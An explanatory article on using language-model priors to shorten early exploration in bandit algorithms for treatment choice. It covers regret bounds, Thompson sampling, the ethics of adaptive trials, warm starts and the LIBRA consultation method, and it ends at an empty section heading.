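# Language-model priors for choosing treatments: reducing early exploration and limiting hallucinated advice

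## Why learning which treatment works costs the first patients, and what a language model can add

Doctors often have several treatments for a condition and no firm evidence about which will suit a given patient. One way to find out is to use a bandit algorithm, which chooses a treatment for each patient, records the outcome, and uses it when choosing for the next. At first the algorithm has no outcomes to guide its choices, so it has to experiment, and some early patients get a worse treatment than they would have received later.

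A large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of writing to predict and generate text, may shorten that period of early exploration. Because the writing includes much of the medical literature, the model can supply a first guess about which treatment works. That guess may be wrong, and some wrong guesses have no basis in evidence.

### Treatment choice as a repeated decision

An algorithm picks a treatment for each patient and later observes the outcome, but nobody sees what the other treatments would have done for that patient. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the name "bandit" for this kind of problem to an old word for a slot machine. A gambler facing several levers, or arms, can find out which one pays best only by pulling them. In medicine, an arm is a treatment or a dose, and the payout is the patient's outcome, often simplified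 to success or failure.

Patients differ, and a contextual bandit chooses a treatment using what the doctor already knows about the patient, called the context. Varatharajah, Berry and colleagues (2018), in *A Contextual-bandit-based Approach for Informed Decision-making in Clinical Trials*, built one on the records of the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin, heparin, both or neither in 19,435 people. They used one fact as context, whether the patient had atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), because it can change the response to heparin, and they ran a separate bandit for each group. With ten yes-or-no facts, this design would need 1,024 groups, and the bandit for each would start with no data. Methods that fit one statistical model across patients reduce this problem, but they also need data before they are useful.

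Every bandit algorithm needs a prior, which is an assumption about each arm before the first outcome. When outcomes are successes or failures, the prior can be expressed as what Russo and colleagues describe as pseudo-counts, the numbers of imaginary patients who did and did not respond. One imaginary success and one imaginary failure make a flat prior, under which every response rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Fourteen successes and six failures give a guess of 70% with a prior weight of 20, meaning the guess counts as much as 20 real patients. Each real outcome then adds one to the matching count.

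The usual measure of how well a bandit does is regret, the total outcome lost compared with giving every patient the best available option. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, write it for T patients as

regret = T × (success rate of the best arm) − (expected number of successes).

Suppose a trial splits 100 patients evenly between two drugs with response rates of 70% and 50%. On average, 35 patients respond to the better drug and 25 to the other, for a total of 60. If all 100 had taken the better drug, an average of 70 would have responded, so the regret is 10 responses. More arms make this worse, because in a trial with K arms and an even split, (K−1)/K of the patients get something other than the best treatment, as *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* points out. With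 four arms, three in four patients do.

### Two standard ways to explore

A greedy rule, which always gives the treatment with the best record so far, can get stuck on a worse one. Russo and colleagues simulated this rule on three arms with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Suppose the worst arm succeeds on its first two tries. Its estimated success rate rises above the 50% assumed for the untried arms, so the rule keeps choosing it. Over time the estimate settles near the true 70%, which is still above 50%, so the rule never tries the two better arms.

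So the algorithm needs to explore, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it. Exploring at random wastes trials. In another of the tutorial's examples, one arm has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five tries. The second arm has practically no chance of being the best, so only the third is worth exploring, but random exploration tries the two equally often.

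Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods handle this by scoring each arm at the top of its confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the data so far. The interval is wide for an arm with few patients and narrows as more are treated, so a neglected arm gets a high score until the evidence against it builds up.

Thompson sampling uses chance instead. For each arm, the algorithm draws one plausible success rate from its current probability distribution for that arm, and gives the patient the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of selection equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best. In the three-arm example, those chances are about 82%, 0% and 18%. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 with patients in mind. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, quotes his reason, a "considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to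 the inferior treatment".

The two rules can lead to quite different choices for the same patient. In the earlier example, the drugs have response rates of 70% and 50%. If 20 of the first 28 patients on the better drug have responded, and 4 of the first 8 on the other, a flat prior brings the counts to 21 out of 30 and 5 out of 10. In the version of UCB that Villar and colleagues tested, each drug's score is its estimated rate plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of patients so far (36) and n is the drug's own count (30 or 10). The better drug scores 0.70 + 0.49 = 1.19 and the other 0.50 + 0.85 = 1.35. Scores can exceed 1 because they are used only to rank the drugs. Patient 37 is therefore certain to get the drug with the poorer record under UCB, but would have only about a 13% chance of getting it under Thompson sampling.

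### What the first patients pay

Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 148 patients and two drugs, this time with response rates of 30% and 50%, and repeated it 10,000 times under each rule. One of the rules, the Gittins index, scores each drug on its expected successes now and in future, taking into account what would be learned by trying it, and always chooses the drug with the highest score. The last column gives the trial's statistical power, which is the chance that it detects the difference between the drugs.

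| Rule | Patients on the better drug | Responders out of 148 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 59 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 65 | 80% |
| Upper confidence bounds | 72% | 66 | 80% |
| Best record so far | 78% | 68 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70 | 36% |
| Better drug for everyone | 100% | 74 | – |

Thompson sampling and UCB both beat the even split with almost no loss of power, but they recover less than half of the 15 responders that it loses. (The Thompson rule here was a cautious version that starts from even odds.) The greedy rule does better than either on average, but its results vary nearly twice as much from one simulated trial to the next, as one would expect of a rule that sometimes keeps choosing the wrong drug.

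*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) used data from a real trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, in which buprenorphine-naloxone had worked for 77% of in-patients and clonidine for 22%. Among 360 simulated in-patients, equal randomisation produced 154 successes on average, and the bandit algorithms produced between 228 and 241. Results came back two weeks late, so an algorithm typically made 24 choices before it saw how they had turned out. Almost all the algorithms had still found the better drug after about 50 patients, helped by the 55-point gap between the treatments. Drugs that differ by ten or twenty points take far longer to tell apart.

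This early stretch, when the algorithm has too little data to separate good options from bad, is called the cold start. Even the best possible strategy can't avoid it. Berry works out that strategy for four patients and two treatments, with flat priors. The first patient has a 50% chance of success whichever treatment is chosen, and the next three have chances of 58%, 56% and 58%. With 100 patients the average rises to 65%, close to the limit of 67%, and Berry concludes that it is always better to get a disease later.

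### Why the cost is an ethical matter

A regret of 10 in the two-drug example stands for ten people who would have responded to a drug they could have been given. Whether anyone wronged them depends largely on what their doctors knew at the time. The usual justification for assigning treatment by chance is equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes theoretical equipoise, where the individual investigator is uncertain, from clinical equipoise, where experts honestly disagree.

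Uncertainty of either sort tends to fade as results arrive. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, equal odds of receiving each treatment make sense at the start but become harder to defend once the data suggest that one arm is inferior. Berry goes further and objects to the tradition of trialists keeping themselves blind to accumulating outcomes so that they can go on randomising. Berry considers it unethical to avoid information on the grounds that it might have ethical implications.

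Critics also use equipoise to argue against adaptive designs. They argue that once the odds shift to favour one treatment, anyone who still gets the other is getting a treatment that is worse by the study's own measure. Robertson and colleagues reply that the critics treat the odds as one person's beliefs and equipoise as a fifty-fifty split, when a divided profession need not be evenly divided. That seems right as a defence of clinical equipoise, but it is less reassuring for patient 37 in the example above, who gets the drug with the poorer record so that the algorithm can collect more data on it.

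That patient would need to understand the arrangement to consent to it, and Robertson and colleagues cite evidence that trial participants struggle to understand and recall the basics even when the odds of receiving each treatment stay fixed. Odds that change with the data are harder to explain. Many volunteers also believe that a trial aims to improve their own outcome, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. The Belmont Report, an American document still central to research ethics, separates medical practice, which serves the individual patient, from research, which seeks general knowledge. A bandit does both with every choice, and Berry thinks the report should change to allow for that.

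A trial's conclusions also affect patients who are treated later. Statisticians call everyone who stands to benefit from them, inside or outside the trial, its patient horizon. By Berry's figures, coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, while Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder, affects fewer than 50 newborns. For the common disease, nearly everyone who stands to benefit is outside the trial, and they lose out if the design fails to find the better treatment. The Gittins index in the table above gains 11 responders over an even split but cuts the chance of detecting the difference between treatments from 81% to 36%. For a rare disease, *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* argues that the priority should be to treat the people in the trial as well as possible, since few others will be left to benefit.

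Statisticians still disagree about adaptive randomisation. Robertson and colleagues decline to give a general verdict. They quote one opponent whose advice is "Just Say No", and supporters who consider it better than balanced randomisation on both ethical and statistical grounds.

Regret is the total loss across patients, so it does not show how that loss is distributed. Ten patients who each lose a little can produce the same regret as one patient who loses a great deal. An algorithm may learn well on average and still expose a particular patient to a treatment that no doctor would have chosen. Learning efficiently and protecting each patient are separate goals, and a language model can affect both.

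### What a language model offers, and how it can be wrong

Berry's small example shows the most that outside knowledge could improve a patient's chance of success. With flat priors, the first patient's chance is one in two. If the true success rates were known from the start, every patient would get the better treatment, and the chance would be two in three. A partly correct prior provides part of that improvement, mostly for early patients, because later treatment choices can already use earlier patients' results.

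Such knowledge often exists before a bandit starts, scattered across trials, guidelines and case reports. A language model can turn it into numbers with little effort. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes one procedure. The researcher writes a prompt that explains the problem, such as which factors might raise the risk of a disease, and specifies the statistical analysis. The prompt asks for several alternative sets of values for the priors, each with a justification and a confidence score.

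There is some evidence from clinical data that language-model priors can reduce the number of patients needed. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) used a language model's priors to analyse adverse events in clinical trials. With 80% of the data, its predictions were as good as or better than those from conventional meta-analytic methods with all of it. However, the task was to estimate how often side effects occur, which is quite different from choosing a treatment. Surprisingly, the best results came from "blind" prompts, which left out information about the disease, and the paper concludes that general clinical expertise was enough. If so, the result provides little evidence about whether a model can identify which of two drugs suits a particular patient.

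At their core, language models capture which sequences of words are probable, as Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) explain in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*. A sentence that gives a drug, a dose and a response rate can be highly probable because it resembles thousands of real ones, even if no study ever measured that rate. Its fluency is therefore no evidence that it is true. Chen and colleagues also list outdated and incomplete knowledge among the common limitations of language models. Even relevant knowledge may not help. In the experiments in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), the model had such knowledge, but a poorly framed prompt still led to more regret than using no language model.

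A language model can give two kinds of bad advice, which need different safeguards. The first is to recommend a reasonable but second-best treatment. Suppose the model recommends the drug with the 50% response rate to patients who would do better on the one with 70%. If doctors do prescribe that drug for the condition, a specialist could defend the choice. *LIBRA* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures such advice by its suboptimality, η, which is the largest loss in outcome for one patient from following the model instead of choosing the best option. Here η is 0.2, or 20 percentage points of response. Following the advice for 100 patients would therefore mean 20 fewer responders than giving them all the better drug, which is twice the loss from ignoring the model and splitting the patients evenly between the two drugs.

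A hallucinated suggestion is a fluent recommendation with no clinical basis, such as a drug that nobody has tested for the condition or a dose far above anything in the guidelines. Cao and colleagues warn of recommendations that "sound convincing but are clinically unfounded or even unsafe". Whether a suggestion is hallucinated depends on its basis rather than its outcome, since an invented response rate may happen to be close to the truth and a well-founded recommendation may still fail.

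A pharmacist with a reference book can stop a dose that a language model has invented before anyone takes it. Only patient outcomes can show which of two established drugs works better in this population. But outcomes are a poor safeguard against dangerous invented advice, because the algorithm learns of the danger only after the advice has harmed someone.

### Three ways in

Chen and colleagues list many ways to use a language model in a bandit algorithm, including defining the arms and reading clinical notes. There are essentially three methods for reducing early exploration.

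The first is synthetic training data. The language model generates imaginary cases with their preferred choices or outcomes, and the bandit trains on them before the first real patient arrives. Alamdari and colleagues proposed this in 2024. Starting from an informative prior or synthetic data instead of from nothing is called a warm start. The bandit starts with any mistakes in the imaginary cases, and such mistakes may be hard to find because they are spread over many records that each look reasonable.

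Alternatively, the model can supply the prior directly, as numbers. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) does this outside medicine, turning the text of user comments into pseudo-counts for Thompson sampling. A similar method uses pseudo-observations, which are predicted outcomes added to the bandit's records as if they came from real cases, usually with less weight. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, that weight shrinks as real data accumulate. Chen and colleagues describe a medical variant in which a language model extracts patient features from clinical notes, a second model uses them to predict how well each treatment would work, and the predictions become the bandit's starting values. Clinicians can easily inspect a prior in this form. Given an estimate of 70% with the weight of 20 patients,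 for example, they can judge whether the estimate is too high or the weight too large.

The third way is to ask the language model for advice when choosing each patient's treatment. The bandit runs on its own data and queries the model about every new patient or, as in LIBRA, only when its own estimates leave the choice unclear. The advice can then reflect details about the patient that a prior did not cover. However, a hallucination at this point is a recommendation for a patient waiting for treatment, and there may be little time to check it.

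## Theory: what a good prior saves and what a confidently wrong one costs

A language model's guess enters a bandit as two numbers, the predicted success rate and the prior weight. A sentence such as "about 70% of patients respond" supplies only the first, so whoever builds the system has to choose the second. After n patients have taken the drug, the estimated success rate is

estimate = (m × guess + successes) / (m + n),

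where m is the prior weight. Before the first patient this equals the guess, and after m patients the guess and the data count equally.

### How long a wrong guess lasts

Suppose a language model predicts that a new drug helps 70% of patients when it really helps 40%, and doctors know that an older drug helps 50%. If the prediction is given the same weight as data from m patients, then after n patients have taken the new drug, about 0.4n have responded and its estimated success rate is about (0.7m + 0.4n) / (m + n). This falls below 50% only once n is more than 2m. A greedy rule, which always chooses the drug with the higher estimate, therefore gives the worse drug to about 40 patients before it switches if m is 20, and to about 4 if m is 2.

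Each of those patients' chance of responding is 10 percentage points lower, so the total loss is about four responders in the first case and 0.4 in the second. In general, the loss is m × (guess − success rate of the older drug), which is 20 × 0.2 in the first case. It doesn't depend on the new drug's true success rate, because the rule switches sooner when the drug is worse. If the new drug helped 49% of patients, the rule would switch after about 400 patients, and each would lose one percentage point. If it helped nobody, the rule would switch after about eight patients, and each would lose a 50% chance of responding. The total loss is about four responders either way, but it falls on far fewer patients when the drug is useless.

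These figures are averages. With a weight of 20, the number of patients before the switch has a standard deviation of about 31, so a run of early successes can make the rule keep choosing the worse drug for many more than 40 patients.

If the weight is small, a few bad results can make the greedy rule abandon a good drug even when the initial guess was correct. Suppose the new drug really does help 70% of patients. With a weight of 2, one failure in the first patient lowers the estimate to 47%, and the rule permanently stops using the drug. Over a long series of patients, the chance that the rule drops the drug at some point is 43%. With a weight of 20, it is about 1 in 2,000. Capping the weight therefore limits the harm from a wrong guess but makes the rule more likely to drop a good drug when the guess is right.

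The weight also determines how confident the prior is. At a weight of 20, a guess of 70% leaves a 3% probability that the new drug is worse than the old one. At a weight of 2, that probability is 24%. Under Thompson sampling, the first patient would therefore have a 97% chance of getting the new drug at a weight of 20 and a 76% chance at a weight of 2.

### How much a good prior saves

With more than two treatments, it helps to measure how much uncertainty a prior leaves about which one is best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, use entropy for this. If p is the prior probability that a given arm is the best, the entropy is

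H = −Σ p ln p,

with one term in the sum for each arm. It is zero when the prior is certain and largest when all arms are equally likely to be best. For eight doses of a drug, each with the same chance, it is ln 8, or 2.08. If the prior instead puts 80% on one dose and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven, the entropy is 0.89.

Russo and Van Roy proved a limit on the expected regret of Thompson sampling. For K separate arms and T patients, with outcomes between 0 and 1, it comes to

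regret ≤ √(K × T × H / 2).

The limit scales with the square root of H, the uncertainty that the prior leaves. In the eight-dose example, the 80% prior lowers the limit by about 35%. A prior would have to remove three-quarters of the uncertainty to halve the limit. The number of patients needed to bring the average regret per patient under a chosen level falls further, by 57% in this example, because it is proportional to H itself.

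The limit is least informative for the earliest patients, whom a prior should help most. With eight doses, 12 patients and no prior knowledge, the limit on total regret is 10, not far below the maximum possible regret of 12.

An upper limit on regret also leaves open whether another algorithm could do much better. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) proved a lower limit of the same form for algorithms that gather at least a minimal amount of information about the problem. The two limits differ by a factor of √(log K), about 1.4 for eight arms, and by unspecified constants. The researchers asked how much outside information a new algorithm would need to match one that had already learned by incurring regret. Together, the limits show roughly how much regret a given amount of information can save.

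Shufaro and colleagues tested the idea with language models, but on multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, a program chose between the answers of a small model and a larger one that cost more to use. In one pairing, with half the questions going to the larger model, choosing by information content gave a regret of 38 over 200 questions, compared with 44.5 for choosing at random. This shows that the measure has practical uses, although exam questions have known answers and wrong answers to them harm no one.

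*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) studies priors from mechanistic models, which are equations for how the body absorbs, uses and clears a drug. Its running example is 5-fluorouracil (5-FU), a chemotherapy drug for colorectal cancer. Doctors usually set the dose by body surface area, but in a German study of 434 patients that the paper cites, only 20% reached the target exposure, while 61% got too little and 19% too much.

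The paper measures a model's value as the mutual information between the dose it recommends and the best dose, which is how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Subtracting this from the original entropy H gives the residual entropy, which replaces H in the regret limits. For eight dose levels, the original entropy is 2.08. The paper calculates, from published figures on how patients differ and how precise the measurements are, that a pre-treatment estimate of how fast a patient clears the drug could reduce this entropy by at most 0.77, to 1.31. That would lower the regret limit by about a fifth. In the paper's simulated patients, the model reduced the entropy by 0.42, which would lower the limit by about a tenth.

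The same calculation would work for a language model if someone knew the mutual information between its recommendations and the best treatments. But high mutual information doesn't guarantee accurate recommendations. A model that always recommended the dose one step above the best one, or the lowest dose when the highest was best, would always be wrong. Its recommendations would still reveal the best dose completely, so its mutual information would be the full 2.08. An algorithm can use that information only if its prior already accounts for how the model errs. The upper limit in the 2026 paper assumes that it does, since the prior there comes from correctly updating on the model's recommendation.

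All these limits also average regret over the cases that the prior allows, weighted by the prior's own probabilities. The average is a fair summary if doses that a model gives an 80% chance of being best are best about 80% of the time. If they are best only 40% of the time, the calculated saving is too large. Liu and Li (2015) point out in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that a prior that is certain about everything has zero entropy, so its average regret is zero by definition, whatever the truth is.

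### When the prior gives the truth a low probability

Liu and Li therefore held the truth fixed and asked how regret depends on p, the probability that the prior gives to it. They analysed a choice between two treatments with only two possible descriptions of how well the treatments work. The worst-case regret of Thompson sampling is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to one, and they proved matching lower bounds for both. Leaving constants aside, the worst-case regret is about 10√T if the prior gives the truth a probability of 1%, and about 0.1√T if it gives 99%.

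In a medical version of the high-regret case, an older drug helps 50% of patients, and a new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. The new drug is better, but the prior gives that only a 1% chance. Thompson sampling then tries it on about one patient in 100, so evidence in its favour arrives very slowly, and an early failure makes another try even less likely. Liu and Li conclude that, in general, Thompson sampling can explore too little. Upper confidence bound methods can have the same problem if a strong prior makes a good drug's confidence interval so narrow that its upper bound stays below its rival's.

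*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* takes this error further.

That 2024 paper describes a safe option that succeeds half the time and a risky one that may succeed three-quarters of the time. For a trial of T patients, the prior probability that the risky option is that good is only 1 in T². With 100 patients, that is 1 in 10,000, and Thompson sampling has about a 1% chance of trying the option on anyone. If the risky option really is better, nearly every patient throughout the trial has a chance of success 25 percentage points lower than it could have been.

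Small differences between priors can cause much larger differences in an algorithm's behaviour. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) compares Thompson sampling under two priors, measuring differences by the largest gap in the probability assigned to any event. It proves that for some pairs of priors, the algorithm's behaviour over T patients differs by at least T/2 times as much as the priors do, or at least 50 times as much for 100 patients.

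Overrating a new drug is easier to correct than underrating it, because every patient who takes the drug adds evidence against the high rating. But overrating can be worse for those patients, because they get a worse treatment than they would have had without the system. When the system underrates a new drug, patients get the usual treatment and miss an improvement.

### How much evidence it takes to overturn false confidence

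In the 2026 paper, Shufaro and colleagues derive the burn-in bound, a minimum loss from overrating a treatment. In their 5-FU example, the prior puts 80% of its probability on one wrong dose out of eight and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the other seven, including the best one. A treatment cycle succeeds if the patient's exposure to the drug falls in the target range. The success rates of the favored dose and the best dose differ by 0.2, which the proof represents as 40% and 60% of cycles.

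The prior gives the wrong dose a probability of 80% and the best dose one-seventh of the remaining 20%, so the odds favour the wrong dose by 28 to 1. Each result from either dose multiplies or divides those odds by 1.5. About 60% of results move the odds towards the truth and 40% move them away, a net gain of one result in five. Cancelling odds of 28 to 1 takes a little over eight net results, or about 41 cycles on average. After allowing for runs in which the algorithm stops by mistake or chance pushes the odds the wrong way, the proof guarantees at least 28 cycles. An algorithm that gives the more probable dose at least as often as the other will give the wrong dose in at least half of them, or at least 14 cycles.

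The second part of the proof concerns identifying the best dose with 99% confidence. To do this, an algorithm must also rule out that the wrong dose is slightly better, which takes at least 46 cycles on the wrong dose, whatever the prior. The published bound is the average of the bounds from the two parts, about 30 cycles. At a loss of 0.2 successful cycles each, the total loss is 6.02 successful cycles.

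| Prior probability on the wrong dose | Minimum cycles on it before the odds tip | Minimum cycles on it under the published bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (all doses equal) | 0 | 20 |
| 80% | 14 | 30 |
| 99% | 34 | 40 |

Under the published formula, a uniform prior needs 20 cycles and the falsely confident prior needs about 10 more. The extra 10 partly reflect the averaging. The 46-cycle requirement for 99% certainty applies to both priors and exceeds both totals, so the formula does not show that the confident prior takes 10 cycles longer to reach certainty. The 14 cycles before the evidence favours the best dose are the clearest measure of the harm the prior does.

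A course of treatment in this example has only 12 cycles. A patient who stayed on the wrong dose throughout would lose 2.4 successful cycles, so one patient's course could not produce a loss of 6.02. An algorithm that started from this prior and learned from one patient alone would usually still favour the wrong dose when treatment ended. It could overturn the prior only by pooling results across patients, in which case the first patients would lose successful cycles and later patients would benefit from what the algorithm had learned.

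The bound assumes that the algorithm observes only whether each cycle hit the target. A blood test is much more informative because it shows how far the exposure was from the target and in which direction. In a clinical study that the paper cites, doctors who monitored blood levels had adjusted the dose for 94% of patients within two cycles. An earlier version of the paper used a different formula, which put the loss at 0.35 for the same example.

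When successes are counted this way, an exposure just below the target range and a toxic overdose both score zero, so a bound on regret does not distinguish doses that were too weak from doses that were dangerous.

### When new patients differ from those in the literature

A language model may give good recommendations for the patients in the studies it learned from and poor ones for others. Shufaro and colleagues prove a proposition about this kind of distribution shift that compares the mutual information between recommended and best treatments in the training and testing populations.

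The proof builds the test population by splitting the possible best treatments into two halves. Patients whose best treatment is in the first half get recommendations as good as before, and the rest get random ones. If the training recommendations were spread evenly over all treatments, the mutual information falls by at least half. The size of the shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is half the original mutual information. With eight doses and perfect recommendations in training, the mutual information would fall from 2.08 to at most 1.04. Half the patients would still get correct recommendations, while the others would have a one in eight chance of getting one.

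This proves that such harmful shifts exist but does not show how common they are, and it is not an experiment on language models. The construction does not depend on language, so it applies to any source of recommendations whose errors can change between populations. The earlier version of the paper illustrated the danger with patients who lack DPD, the enzyme that clears 5-FU from the body, but its figures for the model's information and the size of the shift were rough estimates.

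That version also called for using only physically grounded priors in safety-critical applications. The newer version still states a preference for them and describes language-model priors as unreliable when they are the only prior. The preference is reasonable for 5-FU, where the equations are well studied and a blood test can check them. But the proposition alone does not establish that preference, and many treatment choices have no such equations.

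### When a warm start beats a cold one

The examples so far treat each drug or dose separately. A contextual bandit often shares information across patients through a linear model, which predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of patient and treatment characteristics. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a warm start for this kind of bandit, in which a language model generates synthetic cases and a regression on them supplies the starting weights.

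Call the starting coefficients θ₀ and the true ones θ*. The regression also produces a matrix, A₀, which records how much synthetic data bears on each coefficient and so does the job of the prior weight. The prior-error term is

B₀ = √((θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*)).

This is the distance between the prior's coefficients and the true ones, scaled up where the prior has more weight.

It appears as soon as real patients arrive. Let V be the total weight after some number of patients, made up of A₀ plus the real data. The error in the current coefficients, multiplied by V, has two parts:

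V × (current estimate − θ*) = A₀(θ₀ − θ*) + noise from the real outcomes.

Bayley and colleagues measure the error in a way that accounts for V. Since V is never smaller than A₀, the first part contributes at most B₀. A standard result bounds the noise by β with high probability, so the total error is at most β + B₀. A UCB algorithm's confidence intervals must be wide enough to cover both parts to remain valid. With d coefficients, the resulting regret bound is of order (β + B₀)√(Td), ignoring logarithmic factors.

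A cold start sets every coefficient to zero with a weight of one. Its prior error is therefore ‖θ*‖, the length of the list of true coefficients treated as a vector. The noise terms are of the same order in both cases, so the warm start has the better guarantee if

B₀ < ‖θ*‖.

When the only coefficient is one drug's success rate, the matrix becomes the prior weight m, and B₀ is √m times the error in the guess. In the earlier example, the guess was 70% and the truth was 40%, an error of 0.3. At a weight of 20, B₀ is 1.34, far above the cold-start value of 0.4, so the condition fails. Even at a weight of 2, B₀ is 0.42 and the condition narrowly fails. A guess of 45% would have an error of 0.05 and would meet the condition at any weight below 64.

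The condition is a reason not to generate large amounts of synthetic data and count each case as a real patient. With 10,000 synthetic cases for that one drug, the guess would have to be within 0.4 percentage points of the truth. More cases reduce the random error in the starting coefficients, and the amount this error adds to B₀ stays limited however many cases there are. But a systematic error, such as a language model consistently overrating a drug, adds to B₀ in proportion to the square root of the number of cases. Bayley and colleagues also show that when a share of the synthetic answers is flipped at random, as in their experiments, B₀ grows roughly in line with that share.

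The condition compares upper limits on regret, and the actual regret may be well below either, so the condition cannot establish whether the warm start will do better or worse in practice. It is also hard to check, because B₀ depends on the true coefficients. Bayley and colleagues approximated these by fitting a model to real survey answers, but they did not estimate the cold-start value needed for the comparison. A hospital would have to collect outcomes from its own patients before it could estimate either.

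## Theory: asking the language model only when the algorithm is unsure

A warm start requires deciding, before the first patient arrives, how much to trust the language model. LIBRA, which Cao and colleagues published in January 2026, makes that decision for each patient, consulting the model only when its bandit algorithm is unsure. They claim that good advice reduces early regret, that consultations become rare, and that bad advice never makes LIBRA perform worse than the bandit algorithm alone. The first claim holds, but the proofs of the other two have a gap, and a two-drug example shows that both can fail.

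### How LIBRA chooses

LIBRA recommends a treatment together with a change in the patient's habits or condition, such as more exercise or lower blood sugar. It divides the context into features that can change and features that cannot, such as age. It limits the total size of the change to γ. The bandit has to learn a separate set of feature weights for each treatment.

If the weights were known, the best change would be easy to calculate. Suppose that under one drug, each unit of extra exercise adds 0.3 to the outcome, each unit of salt removed from the diet adds 0.4, and the combined change can be at most one unit of straight-line distance. The best change is proportional to the weights. It adds 0.6 units of exercise and removes 0.8 units of salt, which improves the outcome by 0.5. This assumes that the weights describe what happens when a patient changes their exercise or salt intake.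 If people who exercise more do better for some other reason, the predicted improvement may not occur.

For each patient, LIBRA takes these steps:

1. For every treatment, the bandit finds the lifestyle change with the best outcome under the most favourable weights that still fit the data. It proposes the treatment and change with the highest value, as an upper confidence bound method would.
2. It calculates the confidence interval width for that proposal.
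3. If the width is no more than a threshold, Δ, the patient receives the bandit's proposal.
4. If the width is more than Δ, the language model proposes a treatment and a lifestyle change, and the patient receives those instead. LIBRA does not check them against the outcomes collected so far.
5. The outcome updates the weights of the treatment that the patient received.

The guarantees assume that patients make exactly the change recommended. For the bandit without the language model, Cao and colleagues also analyse what happens when patients deviate at random by a limited amount. The bound on regret rises only slightly, as long as the algorithm observes what each patient actually did.

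### What the theorems promise

The warm-start guarantee covers one patient at a time. If following the language model can lose at most η on this patient, then

regret ≤ max(1, η/Δ) × min(Δ, confidence interval width).

The proof has two cases. When the patient receives the model's proposal, the loss is at most η by definition. Otherwise the patient receives the bandit's proposal, which is the treatment with the highest upper bound. The best treatment's true value cannot exceed that bound, and the proposal's true value cannot be below its lower bound, so the loss is at most the width of the proposal's interval, which is no more than Δ. If both η and Δ are 0.2, even the first patient's chance of responding is within 20 percentage points of the best available, which cannot be guaranteed when a bandit with no data chooses alone.

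The guarantee compares bounds on regret, though. The bandit may propose the best treatment while its interval is still wide because it has little evidence, and LIBRA would then replace that treatment with a worse one.

A second theorem limits the number of consultations over T patients. For K treatments and d features, the limit is of order

d²K (log T)² / Δ².

Halving the threshold therefore allows four times as many consultations. The formula also has large constants. With two drugs, no patient features, success-or-failure outcomes, 95% confidence and a threshold of 0.2, it allows about 17,000 consultations for the first 1,000 patients and restricts nothing until about 32,000 patients have been treated.

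The third theorem adds up the regret. When Δ is close to η, the total is supposed to be of order

min(ηT, d√(KT)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of following the language model for everyone, and the second is the cost of letting the bandit learn alone. They are equal at T = d²K/η². With ten features, four treatments and advice that loses up to 0.2 per patient, that is 10,000 patients, leaving constants aside. Advice that loses at most 0.05 would remain the cheaper choice for up to 160,000.

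Cao and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm. Without advice, regret must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of patients. Part of this regret comes from learning how the features affect each treatment, and part comes from learning which lifestyle change to recommend. The second part rises with the number of changeable features and the size of change allowed. With advice, the minimum regret is the smaller of the regret from learning and ηT. The proof constructs cases in which every plausible answer is within η of the best, so an adviser of that quality may provide no useful information. The upper and lower bounds nearly match when most features can change.

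### Why the threshold depends on the quality of the advice

According to the paper's abstract, LIBRA "never performs worse than a pure bandit algorithm", however unreliable the language model. The theorem guarantees less, because its limit includes the factor max(1, η/Δ). If a hospital sets Δ at 0.05 and the advice can lose 0.2 (η), the limit can be four times the bandit's own. The factor disappears only if Δ is at least η, so the guarantee in the paper's text is conditional on an accurate estimate of η.

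Such an estimate is hard to get because it requires knowing how well the best treatment would have worked for each patient, which is what the bandit is meant to learn. Cao and colleagues suggest asking clinicians how reliable the model is, or adjusting the threshold using held-out data or pessimistic estimates of outcomes. They do not prove that the guarantees still hold under either approach.

The definition of η makes this harder because η must bound the loss from the worst recommendation for any patient. A model that gives excellent advice to 9,999 patients and an invented, useless dose to one may have an η close to 1, the largest possible loss when outcomes range from 0 to 1. A threshold of 1 would satisfy the condition, but the one-patient guarantee would then allow any loss. With that threshold, in the two-drug case with no features, LIBRA would also stop consulting the model about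 a drug once about 20 patients had taken it, leaving little time for the good advice to help.

The total regret from consulting the language model depends on the average loss per consultation, so a theorem about total regret could use the average loss instead of the maximum. However, such a theorem would not limit the harm to an individual patient given a dose that the model invented.

### The gap in the proofs

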